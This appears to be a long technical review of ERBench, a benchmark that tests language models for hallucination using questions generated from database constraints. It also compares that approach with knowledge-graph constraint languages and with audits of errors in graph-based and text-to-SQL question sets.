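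A weakness of this filter is that a model can appear to know everything by always agreeing. Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, responded that it knew 1,496 of the 1,500 airports, but almost none of its explanations named the right airport. GPT-4 responded that it knew only 636, but its explanations named far more airports correctly.

The filter also gives each model a different set of questions, so the main results can't be used to rank the models. Oh and colleagues therefore also report scores on the items that every model claimed to know, and on all items. On the basic film questions, GPT-4 answered 65% correctly for the films it claimed to know, 92% for the 191 films that every model claimed to know, and 58% for the whole table.

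### The measures

ERBench takes answer accuracy (A) and the hallucination rate (H) from Sun and colleagues, and adds two measures that involve explanations. Rationale accuracy (R) is the share of responses whose explanation contains the required name. Answer-rationale accuracy (AR) is the share that meet this condition and also give the correct answer, so it can never be higher than A or R.

Oh and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than what H measures. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers that Firenze and Florence are the same city but explains that both are in the United States. They regard this as a hallucination, but H doesn't count it because the answer is right. It would show up only as a gap between A and AR.

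For questions with several hops, R-ext is the average rationale accuracy over the hops:

R-ext = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

If a model names the right club in 90% of its explanations, the right city in 60% and the right Olympic year in 30%, its R-ext is 60%.

### What the explanations revealed

Besides GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, Oh and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The six models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are now more useful as evidence about the test than about current AI. The five main tables came from Kaggle and GitHub, and the researchers compiled the tables of directors, clubs and Olympic cities from Wikipedia. The constraints therefore seem to be rules the researchers declared for the test, rather than rules a database had enforced as people entered the data.

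GPT-4's results on airports illustrate what the explanations add. It answered 68% of the basic questions correctly but named the right airport in only 23% of its explanations, and it did both in 20% of its responses. A test that graded only answers would have given full credit to the 48% of responses that answered correctly but did not name the right airport. In one of these, GPT-4 correctly said there is an airport at a certain point in Costa Rica but identified it as Nosara Airport, while the table lists Catsa Airport.

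The same point is even clearer from an experiment in which Oh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on questions about 3,000 footballers. Its answer accuracy then rose from 13% to 94% on the basic airport questions and from 0% to 91% on the negated ones, but its rationale accuracy on the basic questions rose only from 1% to 9%. Football questions don't teach a model about airports, so it had probably learned to assume that whatever the question describes exists. That assumption is enough for a nearly perfect score, because the answer is yes to every basic question and no to every negated one.

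The results for films, as percentages, show how much the form of the question matters:

| Model | Basic: A | Basic: R | Negated: A | Negated: R | Multiple choice: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 81 | 6 | 11 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 81 | 51 | 76 | 97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 53 | 100 | 92 | 93 |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | 66 | 0 | 27 | 92 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 | 87 | 15 | 86 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 54 | 100 | 66 | 72 |

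Llama 2 answered "no" to almost everything. It got 5% of the basic film questions right and 100% of the negated ones. Its results for football, airports and books were similar, but it got 76% of the basic song questions right. Anyone who saw only the negated questions would think it was the best model in the table. GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered "yes" to most questions about films.

These habits depended heavily on the prompt. When Oh and colleagues put eight example questions and answers before each film question, Llama 2's scores changed to 67% on the basic form and 74% on the negated one. The examples probably taught the model little about films, so most of its original errors on the basic questions must have had a cause other than missing knowledge.

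### How an explanation can be right when the answer is wrong

In many of these results, rationale accuracy (R) is higher than answer accuracy. This can happen because R only requires the right name to appear in the explanation, even if the answer is wrong.

The negated questions account for some of the difference. When asked whether it was true that there were no 1997 films with DiCaprio and Cameron, GPT-3.5 answered "yes" and explained that their only film together was *Titanic*, from 1997. The program marked the answer wrong and the explanation right. GPT-3.5 may well have meant "yes, there is one". People also answer negated questions inconsistently, so this type of error is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact.

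Negation can't explain Claude 3 Sonnet's results on the basic questions. The model answered 30% of them correctly but named the right film in 87% of its explanations, and it almost never declined to answer. So in 58% of its responses, it denied that such a film existed and then named it.

The order in which the model has to write may be responsible. The prompt asks for yes or no before the explanation, so the model has to commit to an answer before it has written down the film's title. If this is what happened, the model added the explanation afterwards, and it can't be the reasoning behind the answer. Claude may also have identified the film but wrongly denied one of the details, for example that the actor was in it. R would count that explanation as correct too, even though its main claim is false.

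### Results over several hops

The gap between answers and explanations was also wide on the three-hop football questions. GPT-3.5 answered 81% of the basic ones correctly, but its R-ext was 9%. It also got 82% of the negated versions right, so it wasn't just repeating "yes" or "no". It could still have scored this well without knowing the clubs or cities if most of the questions had the same underlying answer, because it could then make the same assumption about every city.

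But the 9% probably understates what GPT-3.5 knew. Oh and colleagues repeated the test with chain-of-thought prompting, using worked examples that named the club, the city and the city's Olympic history. R-ext rose to 67%, while answer accuracy fell to 59%. The examples were about other players, so GPT-3.5 must already have known many of the clubs and cities and left them out of its earlier explanations. A keyword check gives the same result whether a model doesn't know a step or just doesn't mention it. The template for the football questions is also ungrammatical, which may also have lowered the scores.

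GPT-4 had the reverse problem on the two-hop film questions. Its R-ext was 98%, so it nearly always gave the right director and birth year, but it answered only 59% of the basic questions correctly. The only remaining step was to decide whether a year such as 1958 is in the 1950s, which GPT-4 could surely do. With worked examples, its answer accuracy rose to 80%.

Checking each hop helps to locate failures. One question was whether the director of *Pirates of the Caribbean: On Stranger Tides* was born in the 1960s. Gemini Pro correctly identified Rob Marshall but answered that his date of birth was not publicly available. When the researchers asked separately for Marshall's birth year, it gave 1960. The model could produce both facts but did not combine them, and a score for the final answer alone would not have shown this.

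Oh and colleagues also calculated how often a model got one hop right depending on whether it had got the previous one right. On the basic football questions, GPT-4 named the right city 99% of the time after naming the right club, and 35% of the time otherwise. They conclude that early errors lead to more errors later. This is plausible, since a wrong club usually leads to a wrong city. But some of the difference may reflect how well known the players and clubs are, because a model that knows a player's club is also more likely to know about that club.

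### How reliable the keyword check is

An explanation can contain the right name and still be nonsense. To find out how often this happens, Oh and colleagues read 500 random responses to single-hop questions from each model and compared their judgements with the program's. Agreement ranged from 92.8% for Llama 2 to 97.4% for GPT-3.5 and averaged about 95.5%.

They then used GPT-4 as a judge on a larger scale. Its judgments matched those of the human checkers on 93.8% of 3,000 responses, so they used it to grade 15,000 question-answer pairs for each model. Its grades matched the program's on 88.4% of the pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the lowest rate, and 97.7% for Mistral 7B, the highest.

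These figures show that the program is good at detecting whether a model has named the right thing, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect sound reasoning. GPT-4 was asked whether the model's explanation and the correct one referred to the same item with the same properties, which mostly tests whether the names match. Many of the cases were also easy. Nearly all of Mistral 7B's explanations had errors, such as naming the wrong airport, that both a human reader and a keyword search would reject.

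Claude 3 Sonnet's results suggest that the human checkers were lenient too. Its explanation named the right film but its answer was wrong in 58% of its responses to the basic film questions and 71% of its responses to the negated ones. If the sample was spread evenly over the five subjects and three question forms, such responses made up about 9% of it. Yet the checkers disagreed with the program on only 3.2% of Claude's responses, so they must have accepted many explanations that identified the film correctly, even when the conclusion was wrong.

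Most of the errors they did find were explanations that contradicted themselves. Others gave false information about the right item or used a form of its name that the program handled wrongly. To address the contradictions, Oh and colleagues suggest having the model answer each question several times and keeping the most consistent response, though they did not test this.

ERBench acknowledges that its main limitation is checking only for keywords. In an episode of the podcast *Abstracts* about the work, Whang calls the keyword check "just the first step" (Huizinga, Wang and Whang, 2024). The check suits factual questions with short explanations, but for long explanations a program would also have to understand the rest of the text.

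### Later assessments and related tests

The most detailed outside assessment of ERBench comes from Meta. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls it a promising way to measure extrinsic hallucination, which is output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. The paper distinguishes this from factual error. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. On this view, a wrong answer in ERBench is a hallucination only if the fact was in the training data. ERBench's filter for known items is meant to ensure this, but it relies on the model's self-report.

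Bang and colleagues criticize ERBench for not measuring false refusals, where a model declines to answer a question that it should be able to answer. Gemini Pro, for example, claimed to know 1,485 of the 1,500 books and then declined about 99% of the basic questions about them. Its hallucination rate was therefore only 1%, but its answer accuracy was close to zero, and almost every answer it did attempt was wrong. In their own test of short factual questions, Bang and colleagues report how often a model refuses, and calculate the hallucination rate only from the questions it tries to answer. Readers can calculate the same rate from ERBench's results by dividing H by A + H.

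Several newer projects also start from databases. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, extend functional dependencies to facts that hold only for a certain period. *RelationalFactQA* (2025) describes a test in which a model has to produce an entire table from memory and is graded on the table's accuracy and completeness. Its builders selected the questions by hand from collections originally made for translating English into database queries.

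*PEARL* (2026) applies the idea of following foreign keys to another problem, finding the tables that a question requires. A language model receives a chain of tables with the keys that link them, and must write a question that expresses each link in ordinary words without mentioning column names. This avoids the stilted templates that ERBench uses. *PEARL* also has a model write questions about pairs of tables with no foreign key between them. A two-table question can therefore be written without a declared key, but then the rows are not guaranteed to match up.

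### Four claims about knowledge graphs

Oh and colleagues argue in an appendix that databases have fundamental advantages over knowledge graphs as a source of questions. Their first reason is data quality, since the facts in a graph may be harder to keep consistent without a fixed schema.

They also claim that integrity constraints are "unique to RDBs" (relational databases). Much of the argument depends on this, because if graphs can have equivalent constraints, builders can use them to generate and check questions in the same way, and choosing between the two formats becomes a matter of convenience.

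Oh and colleagues also argue that graphs make it hard to build long multi-hop questions, because the builders of earlier multi-hop sets had to choose the linking entities or write logical rules by hand. That is fair to the sets they cite, but newer programs need less manual work. *IRB*'s program automatically joins two small graphs when the entity it has hidden in one also appears in the other, and Amanlou and colleagues' program follows paths of whatever length the user sets. A foreign key still has an advantage over both, because it guarantees that every row has a next step.

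Finally, they say that most graph-based tests check only the final answer, because without dependencies it is hard to know which words in an explanation matter. The claim about the tests is largely true, but the reason is less convincing, since a program that writes a question by following links in a graph has already passed through the intermediate entities. If it went from the Harry Potter film to Chris Columbus to 1958, it could save the name "Chris Columbus" and search for it in the explanation later. A dependency adds the assurance that no other name would be acceptable. This matters more for some relations than for others, because most films have one director but several actors, and a program that accepted only one particular actor's name would reject many sound explanations.

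Despite these criticisms, Oh and colleagues describe ERBench as a complement to graph-based tests. The scale of their experiments supports this view. Their five main tables have fewer than 7,500 records in total, and someone had to choose the dependencies for each table, whereas Liu and colleagues' 633 relations covered 16.9 million triples.

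## Whether knowledge graphs can carry the same constraints

Knowledge graphs can have integrity constraints, as relational databases do, and researchers have designed several languages for writing them. The two kinds that ERBench needs, functional dependencies and foreign keys, both have graph equivalents. However, public graphs rarely enforce such constraints, which matters if a benchmark builder needs the data store to enforce them.

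### Languages for graph constraints

Knowledge graphs come in two main formats, RDF and property graphs. DBpedia and Wikidata publish triples in RDF, which is a standard format. In a property graph, nodes and links can hold named values, so a film's title and year can be stored inside the film's node. Software can convert each format into the other, as Scherp and colleagues note, but the formats have different constraint languages.

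A graph functional dependency (GFD) closely resembles the relational version. It consists of a pattern to look for in the graph and a condition that every match must meet. *Expressive Power of Property Graph Constraint Languages* (Dumbrava, Francis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a social network in which two members of the same forum must speak the same language. To check this, a program finds every pair of people who share a forum and compares the languages recorded on their nodes.

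A GFD can't require another node or link to exist, which is the main purpose of a foreign key. A graph generating dependency (GGD) can, because its second half may be another pattern. For example, it can require anyone who wrote a message in a forum to have a membership link to that forum. GFDs and GGDs both adapt rules from relational database theory.

PG-Keys, a language for property graphs, has three keywords, which Dumbrava and colleagues illustrate with the same network:

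- MANDATORY: everyone who has posted a message has an email address.
- EXCLUSIVE: no two people have the same email address.
- SINGLETON: a message has at most one creator.

The first two together work like a database key, and the third works like a functional dependency from a message to its creator. Dumbrava and colleagues prove that PG-Keys are strictly more expressive than GFDs, and that GGDs are strictly more expressive than PG-Keys. GFDs are enough for ERBench's functional dependencies, but its foreign keys need PG-Keys or GGDs.

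*PG-Schema* (Angles, Bonifati and colleagues, 2023) combines PG-Keys with declarations of what types of node and link a graph may contain. In its example of a graph for detecting fraud, a "charges" link can only run from a transaction to a credit card. If the designer marks the schema as strict, the graph can't contain anything the schema doesn't describe, much as a table can't hold a value without a column. A loose schema allows new kinds of data.

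For RDF graphs, the World Wide Web Consortium recommends SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A SHACL shape lists conditions for one kind of node. A shape for films might require one title, one release year and one director, who must be a person. A program then checks every film and reports the ones that fail. Core SHACL cannot directly express the rule that no two films may share both title and year, but an extension lets people write such rules in SPARQL. When Ferranti and colleagues translated Wikidata's 32 constraint types, they could not express all of them in core SHACL, but they could find violations of every type with SPARQL queries.

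Wikidata has its own constraints, which *Wikidata on MARS* (Patel-Schneider and Martin, 2020) describes as regularities that should generally hold but may have exceptions. For example, "spouse" has a symmetric constraint, so if one person's page lists a spouse, the spouse's page should link back. If it doesn't, the software reports a problem but does not infer the missing link, and an editor can add it or accept the exception. In June 2020, over 3,800 spouse links had no link back, so a program that looked at only one partner's page would sometimes have missed a marriage.

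Rules about types can also fail if a program checks only direct instances. In the same month, Wikidata had more than 7.9 million instances of "human" but only about 30 direct instances of "person". "Human" is a subclass of "person", so a program that enforces the rule "a director must be a person" has to follow the subclass link, or it will reject almost every director.

### The Harry Potter dependency in a graph

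In the Movie table, title, year → director means that rows with the same title and year must have the same director. In a property graph, the film's node holds the title and year, and a "directed by" link connects it to a node for Chris Columbus. The dependency then takes three rules, written here in a simplified version of Dumbrava and colleagues' notation, where x is a film and y is a person:

1. x: Film ⇒ MANDATORY (x.title, x.year). Every film has a title and a year.
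2. x: Film ⇒ EXCLUSIVE (x.title, x.year). No two film nodes have the same title and year.
3. x: Film ⇒ SINGLETON (y), x –directed by→ y. A film has at most one director.

Suppose a program searches for the director of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* (2001) and finds two matches. By rule 2, both matches start from the same film node. By rule 3, that node leads to only one director, so both must end at the same person, as the dependency requires. Rule 1 isn't needed for the argument, but it ensures that the program has a title and a year to put in the question.

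These rules are slightly stricter than the original dependency, which would allow two nodes for the same film if both had the same director. A single GFD expresses the dependency exactly. If y₁ is the director of film x₁ and y₂ is the director of film x₂, it is

if x₁.title = x₂.title and x₁.year = x₂.year, then y₁ = y₂

The stricter version is more useful for a benchmark, because duplicate nodes would lead to duplicate questions. A builder will probably also want a fourth rule, MANDATORY (y), so that every film has at least one director.

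The program can now find the required keyword in the graph as ERBench finds it in a table. It chooses a film, puts the title and year into a template, follows the "directed by" link and saves the name it finds there. Rules 2 and 3 ensure it can't find a second name.

ERBench's basic film questions use a different dependency, from release year, star and director to title. This takes one rule, in which s is the star and d is the director:

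x: Film ⇒ EXCLUSIVE (x.year, s, d), x –starring→ s, x –directed by→ d

Under the rule, no two films share the same year, star and director. Given 2001, Emma Watson and Chris Columbus, the program finds the one film with that year and links to that star and director, then looks for its title in the explanation. The graph is arguably a more natural format for this rule, because a film can have any number of "starring" links, while ERBench's table has room for four main stars.

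Graphs do need some care over where each fact goes. Schrott, Jakubowski and Hose (2026), in *Graph-Native Normalization*, use the example of a university where everyone who teaches a course must use the same textbook. If the graph records the textbook on every link between a lecturer and the course, somebody can update one link and forget another. Once someone has stated this dependency, the paper's method moves the textbook to the course's node, which stores it once. Similarly, Columbus's birth year belongs on his node, not on his links to films, where two copies could differ.

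Database designers have used normalization to remove this kind of repetition since the 1970s. The first method for property graphs is much more recent and covers only dependencies within nodes. Schrott and colleagues extend it to dependencies within links and between links and nodes. In one of their examples, title and year identify a course, which is almost identical to the film key.

### Writing a rule, enforcing it and using it

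These translations show that graphs can have integrity constraints, so Oh and colleagues are wrong to call such constraints unique to relational databases. Their weaker claim that data integrity may be harder to maintain in a graph has better support. Schrott and colleagues also blame the lack of strict schemas for redundancy and inconsistency in graphs, and say the problem has received little attention.

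Angles and colleagues inspected eleven property graph systems and found that none had comprehensive support for schemas, though some have partial support. Neo4j, a widely used graph database, has keys that require each node to have certain properties and prevent any two nodes from sharing the same values for them, which covers rules 1 and 2 above. PG-Schema is a candidate for the second edition of GQL, the international standard query language for property graphs. If it becomes part of the standard, designers will have a common way to declare all these rules, though each vendor will still have to implement PG-Schema.

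Wikidata only warns editors when an edit breaks a constraint, whereas a relational database rejects the edit if the designer has declared the constraint. But many datasets that people call databases are plain files, which don't enforce constraints. Some of ERBench's tables came from Wikipedia, so their facts have much the same origin as those in DBpedia.

Enforcing constraints when data is entered also matters less to a benchmark builder than to a bank, because the builder can leave out any data that breaks them. For the film question, a program can group Wikidata's films by title and year, discard every group with more than one film, and then discard any film that doesn't have exactly one recorded director. The remaining films satisfy the dependency whether or not Wikidata enforces it.

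However, filtering excludes films with more than one director, such as *The Matrix*, so a test made this way will under-represent films by teams. The filter also can't detect a second director whom nobody has recorded. A table with one director column has similar problems, because whoever fills it in has to leave out either a co-directed film or one of its directors.

Benchmark builders seem more likely to write such filters into their own programs than to use a constraint language. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) studies how well models absorb new facts, which required millions of questions. It draws these from Wikidata5M, a collection of about 22 million triples with 822 relations, and keeps only the relations that should give each subject a single object. This amounts to declaring the functional dependency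 subject → object for each relation kept.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard that is to get right. It asks for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship. The program goes from Curie to France, then to François Bayrou, then to his birthplace, Bordères. But Curie was born a subject of the Russian Empire and became French by marriage, so "country of citizenship" has more than one defensible value for her. Bayrou had also left office by the time the paper appeared. A database designer who declared the same dependencies would have made the same mistakes.

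Programs can also look for constraints in existing data. *Discovery of Keys for Graphs* (Alipourlangouri and Chiang, 2022) describes a program that searches a graph for keys, which are combinations of values and links that identify entities uniquely. In the paper's example from DBpedia, a name and a city identify a college, and a name and a country identify a city. The country matters because there is a Dublin in Ireland and another in the United States. The program also measures how many entities each key can identify, since a key such as name and motto is little use if many colleges have no motto.

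A key found this way may hold only by coincidence. If a small graph has no two films with the same title, the program could treat the title alone as a key, and that rule would fail as soon as someone added a remake with the same title. A person still has to judge whether the rule makes sense, and that person can also be wrong. Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2019), in *Linked Open Data Validity*, warn that ontologies can contain logical errors whether people or programs write them.

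### What joins and links guarantee

Constraints matter more for questions with several hops, because each additional hop can lead to a dead end or to several equally good answers. At every hop, the next entity must exist, have the right type and be the only match. The table below compares what a foreign key and a link guarantee.

| | Join through a foreign key | Link in a graph without constraints | Link in a graph with constraints |
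|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a next entity? | Yes, unless the column can be empty | Only if someone has added the link | Yes, with a MANDATORY rule |
| Is it the right type? | It must be in the other table | Not necessarily | Yes, if the schema fixes the types at both ends |
| Is it the only one? | Yes, if each row holds one value | Not necessarily | Yes, with a SINGLETON rule |

Even with a foreign key, SQL, the standard language for relational databases, allows the director column to be empty unless the designer forbids it. The key also doesn't guarantee that the director's birth year is filled in.

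Even without declared constraints, a property graph guarantees that every link has a node at each end, so a film can't be linked to a director who isn't in the graph. But somebody could create a new node called "Chris Colombus" and link the film to it, whereas the foreign key would reject the misspelt name. To prevent this, the graph's designer would need a further rule, for example that every director must have a birth year.

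A foreign key leads to a single entity only because the director column holds one value per film. Films usually have several actors, so a database would usually list them in a separate table with one row for each pair of film and actor. Foreign keys can ensure that every film and actor in that table exists, but they don't limit a film to one actor. A question about "the actor in the film" would be as ambiguous in the database as in a graph.

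If every relation in a chain has only one object per subject, the whole chain has only one answer. Such relations combine in a graph just as dependencies do in joined tables. If the relations have several objects per subject, the possible answers multiply with each hop. For example, if a film has three producers with two children each, the question "Who is the child of the film's producer?" may have six correct answers.

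### Whether people have to choose the connections

Oh and colleagues argue that people have to choose the bridge entities, which connect one fact to the next, or write logical rules by hand, and they cite one dataset as evidence of each problem. HotpotQA, which they cite for bridge entities, is a weak example of a graph-based method because crowd workers wrote most of its questions from Wikipedia articles.

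The second is 2WikiMultiHopQA, which does use a knowledge graph. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe making its 192,606 questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia. For questions with a bridge, a program picks an entity at random, follows a link to a second entity (the bridge) and then follows another link to the answer. The first entity's Wikipedia article must mention the bridge but not the answer, so that a reader can't skip a step.

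Only 7,478 questions, about 4% of the dataset, depend on the logical rules. One rule is that the father of someone's father is that person's paternal grandfather, which lets the program generate a question about a grandfather without mentioning the father. Ho and colleagues checked 28 rules by hand, starting from those a program had found automatically. Another 86,979 questions combine two links without such a rule, for example by asking for the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*.

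People chose the relations and wrote the question templates. For the questions that combine two links, they selected 13 relations for the first link and 22 for the second, and ended up with 799 templates. This is a lot of work, but ERBench also needs people to choose the dependencies and write templates. How much preparation a benchmark needs depends more on how many subjects it covers than on whether its facts come from a graph.

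Ho and colleagues also applied constraints, though they didn't call them that. They discarded a question if its first link could lead to more than one entity. For questions that compare the directors or producers of two films, they used only films with one director or one producer. This is the third Harry Potter rule, applied to individual films rather than the whole graph. Checking each film keeps more data than Dhankhar and colleagues' method, which removes a whole relation if its subjects can have several objects.

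The rule for discarding ambiguous questions, as described, covers only the first link. The second link can use relations such as "child" and "award received", which often have several values. For example, the stored answer to the *La La Land* question is Bernd Eichinger, but the distributor, Summit Entertainment, had several founders. A SINGLETON rule on both links would have removed this question.

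### Longer questions from walks through a graph

Since 2025, developers have made much longer questions from graphs to train search agents, which are language models that search the web and open pages to find answers. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that walks five to nine steps through a graph. At each step it considers only neighbours with four to eight outgoing links, to avoid dead ends and very famous entities. A language model then chooses the neighbour that best fits the path so far.

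The answer is a detail about the last entity on the path. Another model makes the clues vaguer, for example by replacing an exact date with a range. This process produced 3,250 questions without anyone choosing bridge entities or writing logical rules. ERBench's longest questions have three hops, so the argument that long chains are hard to build without foreign keys no longer holds.

Later systems check more carefully that each link is real. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling groups of 10 to 40 connected entities from Wikidata5M and a Chinese graph. Because triples are "often lossy and sometimes out-dated", a program searches for further evidence about each one before a model writes the question. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a program builds chains of links between Wikipedia articles, with six hops for the hardest questions. It looks for a passage that supports each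 step and discards the whole chain if it can't find one. These checks test whether a fact has support outside the graph, which a foreign key can't do.

It is harder to guarantee that a long question has only one answer. In *K2-Horizon*, the walk starts at the hidden answer and tends towards well-known entities, while the question starts from the last entity and works back. A relation with one result in one direction can have many in the other. For example, a film may have one director, and the director has one birthplace, but thousands of people may have been born there. Evidence that each link is real doesn't rule out the other people born there.

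Some developers explicitly require each question to have a unique answer. *Iris* (2026) requires a minimum number of links and a path that leads only to the intended answer. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) instead prompts a language model to write a "uniquely solvable" question and to resolve ambiguous facts by searching the web. The model may fail to follow this prompt, so it gives less assurance than a constraint that a program can check.

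Even a unique path can become ambiguous when a program makes the clues vaguer. In the example above, the year 2001, Emma Watson and Chris Columbus identify one film. If the program changes the year to "the early 2000s", the clues also fit the second Harry Potter film, which came out in 2002. The original dependency no longer applies because the question has lost one of the exact values that determined the answer. A builder would need to check the final question against the graph again, and would need to do the same with a database.

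Lu and colleagues' method has no such check, and how they select difficult questions may make the problem worse. They gave each question four times to a model with basic search tools and kept it only if every attempt failed. A question with a wrong or ambiguous stored answer is very likely to be kept. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and the model solves 80% of the sound ones at least once and none of the faulty ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

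## How often the stored facts and the questions are wrong

The 5% in that example is invented, and real question sets can be much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets based on knowledge graphs and found that, on average, only 57% had a correct stored answer. A model that knew every fact would still lose marks on about four questions in ten. Database constraints should prevent some kinds of error but not others, so whether a database would have done better depends on what went wrong with the other 43%.

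### The audit of 16 question sets

Researchers built most of these sets to evaluate systems that look up answers in a graph, whereas the benchmarks described earlier mostly test what a model remembers. Both kinds consist of facts from a graph, questions about them and stored answers. Two annotators reviewed each sampled question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The samples from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) were larger because about 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 had relied on one or both.

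| Question set | Graph | Questions checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Freebase | 60 | 98.7% |
| CFQ | Freebase | 60 | 71.7% |
| GraphQuestions | Freebase | 60 | 70.0% |
| KQA Pro | Freebase and Wikidata | 60 | 66.7% |
| CSQA | Wikidata | 60 | 65.0% |
| ComplexQuestions | Freebase | 60 | 63.3% |
| QALD-9-Plus | DBpedia and Wikidata | 60 | 63.3% |
| QALD-9 | DBpedia | 60 | 61.7% |
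| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 | 52.0% |
| CWQ | Freebase | 300 | 49.3% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 60 | 45.0% |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 60 | 43.3% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | DBpedia and Wikidata | 60 | 38.3% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies, a graph about films | 60 | 20.0% |

These figures are imprecise. The 15 rows average 56%, not 57%, and no sample of 60 can produce 98.7%. Zhang and colleagues also give 25% for MetaQA elsewhere. With 60 questions, random sampling alone gives Dynamic-KGQA's 45% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even the top of that range, about 58%, would be a bad result for a test.

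The annotators were also strict. For a MetaQA question about the release dates of all films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, they marked the stored list as incomplete and outdated because it lacks a film from 2023, although the dataset dates from 2018. Any list of a living director's films will eventually fail by this standard, which may help explain MetaQA's very low score.

The table doesn't support blaming the errors on either people or programs, and careful checking may matter more than who or what writes the questions. People wrote the questions in QALD-9 (61.7%), while a program generated the queries behind CFQ (71.7%) from a grammar. WebQSP began with Google's search suggestions, and crowd workers supplied the answers. A language model wrote the questions in Dynamic-KGQA, which did slightly worse. Only FreebaseQA did very well. Its builders matched existing trivia questions to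 Freebase triples and had people check the matches.

The audit covers only graphs, which is its biggest limitation for comparing graphs with databases. To show that tables do better than the 57% average, somebody would have to check questions from tables to the same standard.

### Errors that a schema could have prevented

Zhang and colleagues give examples of each kind of error they found. The last column of this table is an assessment of whether a schema with suitable constraints would have prevented each error.

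| Error | Example | Would a schema have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer of the wrong type | Where Andy Murray started playing tennis: 2005 | Yes, if it required a place |
| Wrong answer of the right type | The husband of Bill Clinton's daughter: Chelsea Clinton | No, because the answer is still a person |
| Outdated | The president of Peru "now": Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 | No, unless it required dates |
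| Incomplete | The animals supporting the British coat of arms: a lion, with no unicorn | Only if it fixed the number of values |
| Ambiguous | What George Wilson does for a living | Partly, because a key shows which details identify him |
| Trivial | Who wrote the 1970 book *Future Shock* | No |
| Subjective | What to do in Atlanta today with children | Yes, because no column could hold the answer |

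Type rules would have caught some of the strangest cases. One KQA Pro question asks whether Bristol or Jerusalem is lower above sea level, but its identifier for Jerusalem belongs to a musician. A rule that only places have an elevation would have excluded it. A key would also have helped with a WebQSP question about "the book" by Charles Darwin, which has 153 stored answers. Removing the duplicates would leave 94, although the question's wording implies only one book.

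The Andy Murray example shows why checking stored facts against the schema may not be enough. The year 2005 may well be a correct date in Freebase that an annotator attached to the wrong question, in which case the data would violate no schema rule. The constraint has to apply to the question too, for example by requiring that the answer to any "where" question is a place. A template for a single relation does this automatically, whether it draws on a graph or a table.

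Trivial questions are less of a concern in a test of what models remember, because such a test needs some easy questions, and an easy question with the right answer isn't an error. They matter more in a test of how well a system searches. FreebaseQA is too easy for that purpose, since OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.4% of it without seeing the graph.

Other questions go wrong when a program or a person puts a correct fact into words. *Dynamic-KGQA* has a question about an actor born in the same country as Albert Einstein, and the stored answer is George C. Scott, who was born in the United States. Einstein later became an American citizen, so the program may have followed a link for citizenship and the language model may have described it as birth. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) describes a similar problem in the PathQuestion dataset, where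 a question calls someone a daughter although the data lists him as male. That example comes from a preliminary check of wording, which doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

ERBench has the same weakness. Its football table lists each player's nationality, but Oh and colleagues turn this into the statement that the player "was born in" that country. A correct entry for Raheem Sterling, who played for England but was born in Jamaica, would produce a false statement. One of their hand-written example questions is about Burnley's number 28, but the answer they supply names a player who wore number 2. Constraints on the table could not have prevented either mistake.

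Benchmarks that test whether a model can translate a question into SQL provide more evidence about tables. In these, the stored answer to each question is a database query. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of BIRD, a widely used benchmark of this kind. The review corrected 412 of the roughly 1,500 entries in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for evaluation. Most often, only the stored query was wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers 498 questions from a smaller version of BIRD and 121 from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. It concludes that annotation errors are common enough to make such benchmarks and their leaderboards unreliable.

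Some of BIRD's errors closely resemble those in the graph audit. *SALUS* (2026) describes a question asking for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the stored query returns only one row. Another question assumes that only one human superhero is 185 cm tall. Human annotators wrote these questions and queries, so BIRD resembles WebQSP more than ERBench, whose templates follow declared dependencies. But its errors show that a schema alone doesn't prevent incomplete or ambiguous questions.

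*WorkSurface-Bench* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two formats directly. It tests AI agents on questions that may require a graph, tables, documents or a combination. Three annotators reviewed 200 of the questions, including 30 that needed only the graph and 40 that needed only tables, and judged every stored answer correct by majority vote. The builders had computed or checked each answer against the data and had never copied one from a model's free text.

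No errors were found, but with samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 10% for the graph questions and 7% for the table questions. The standard was also easier, because an answer only had to agree with the supplied data. Still, the result suggests that careful builders can get good questions from either format.

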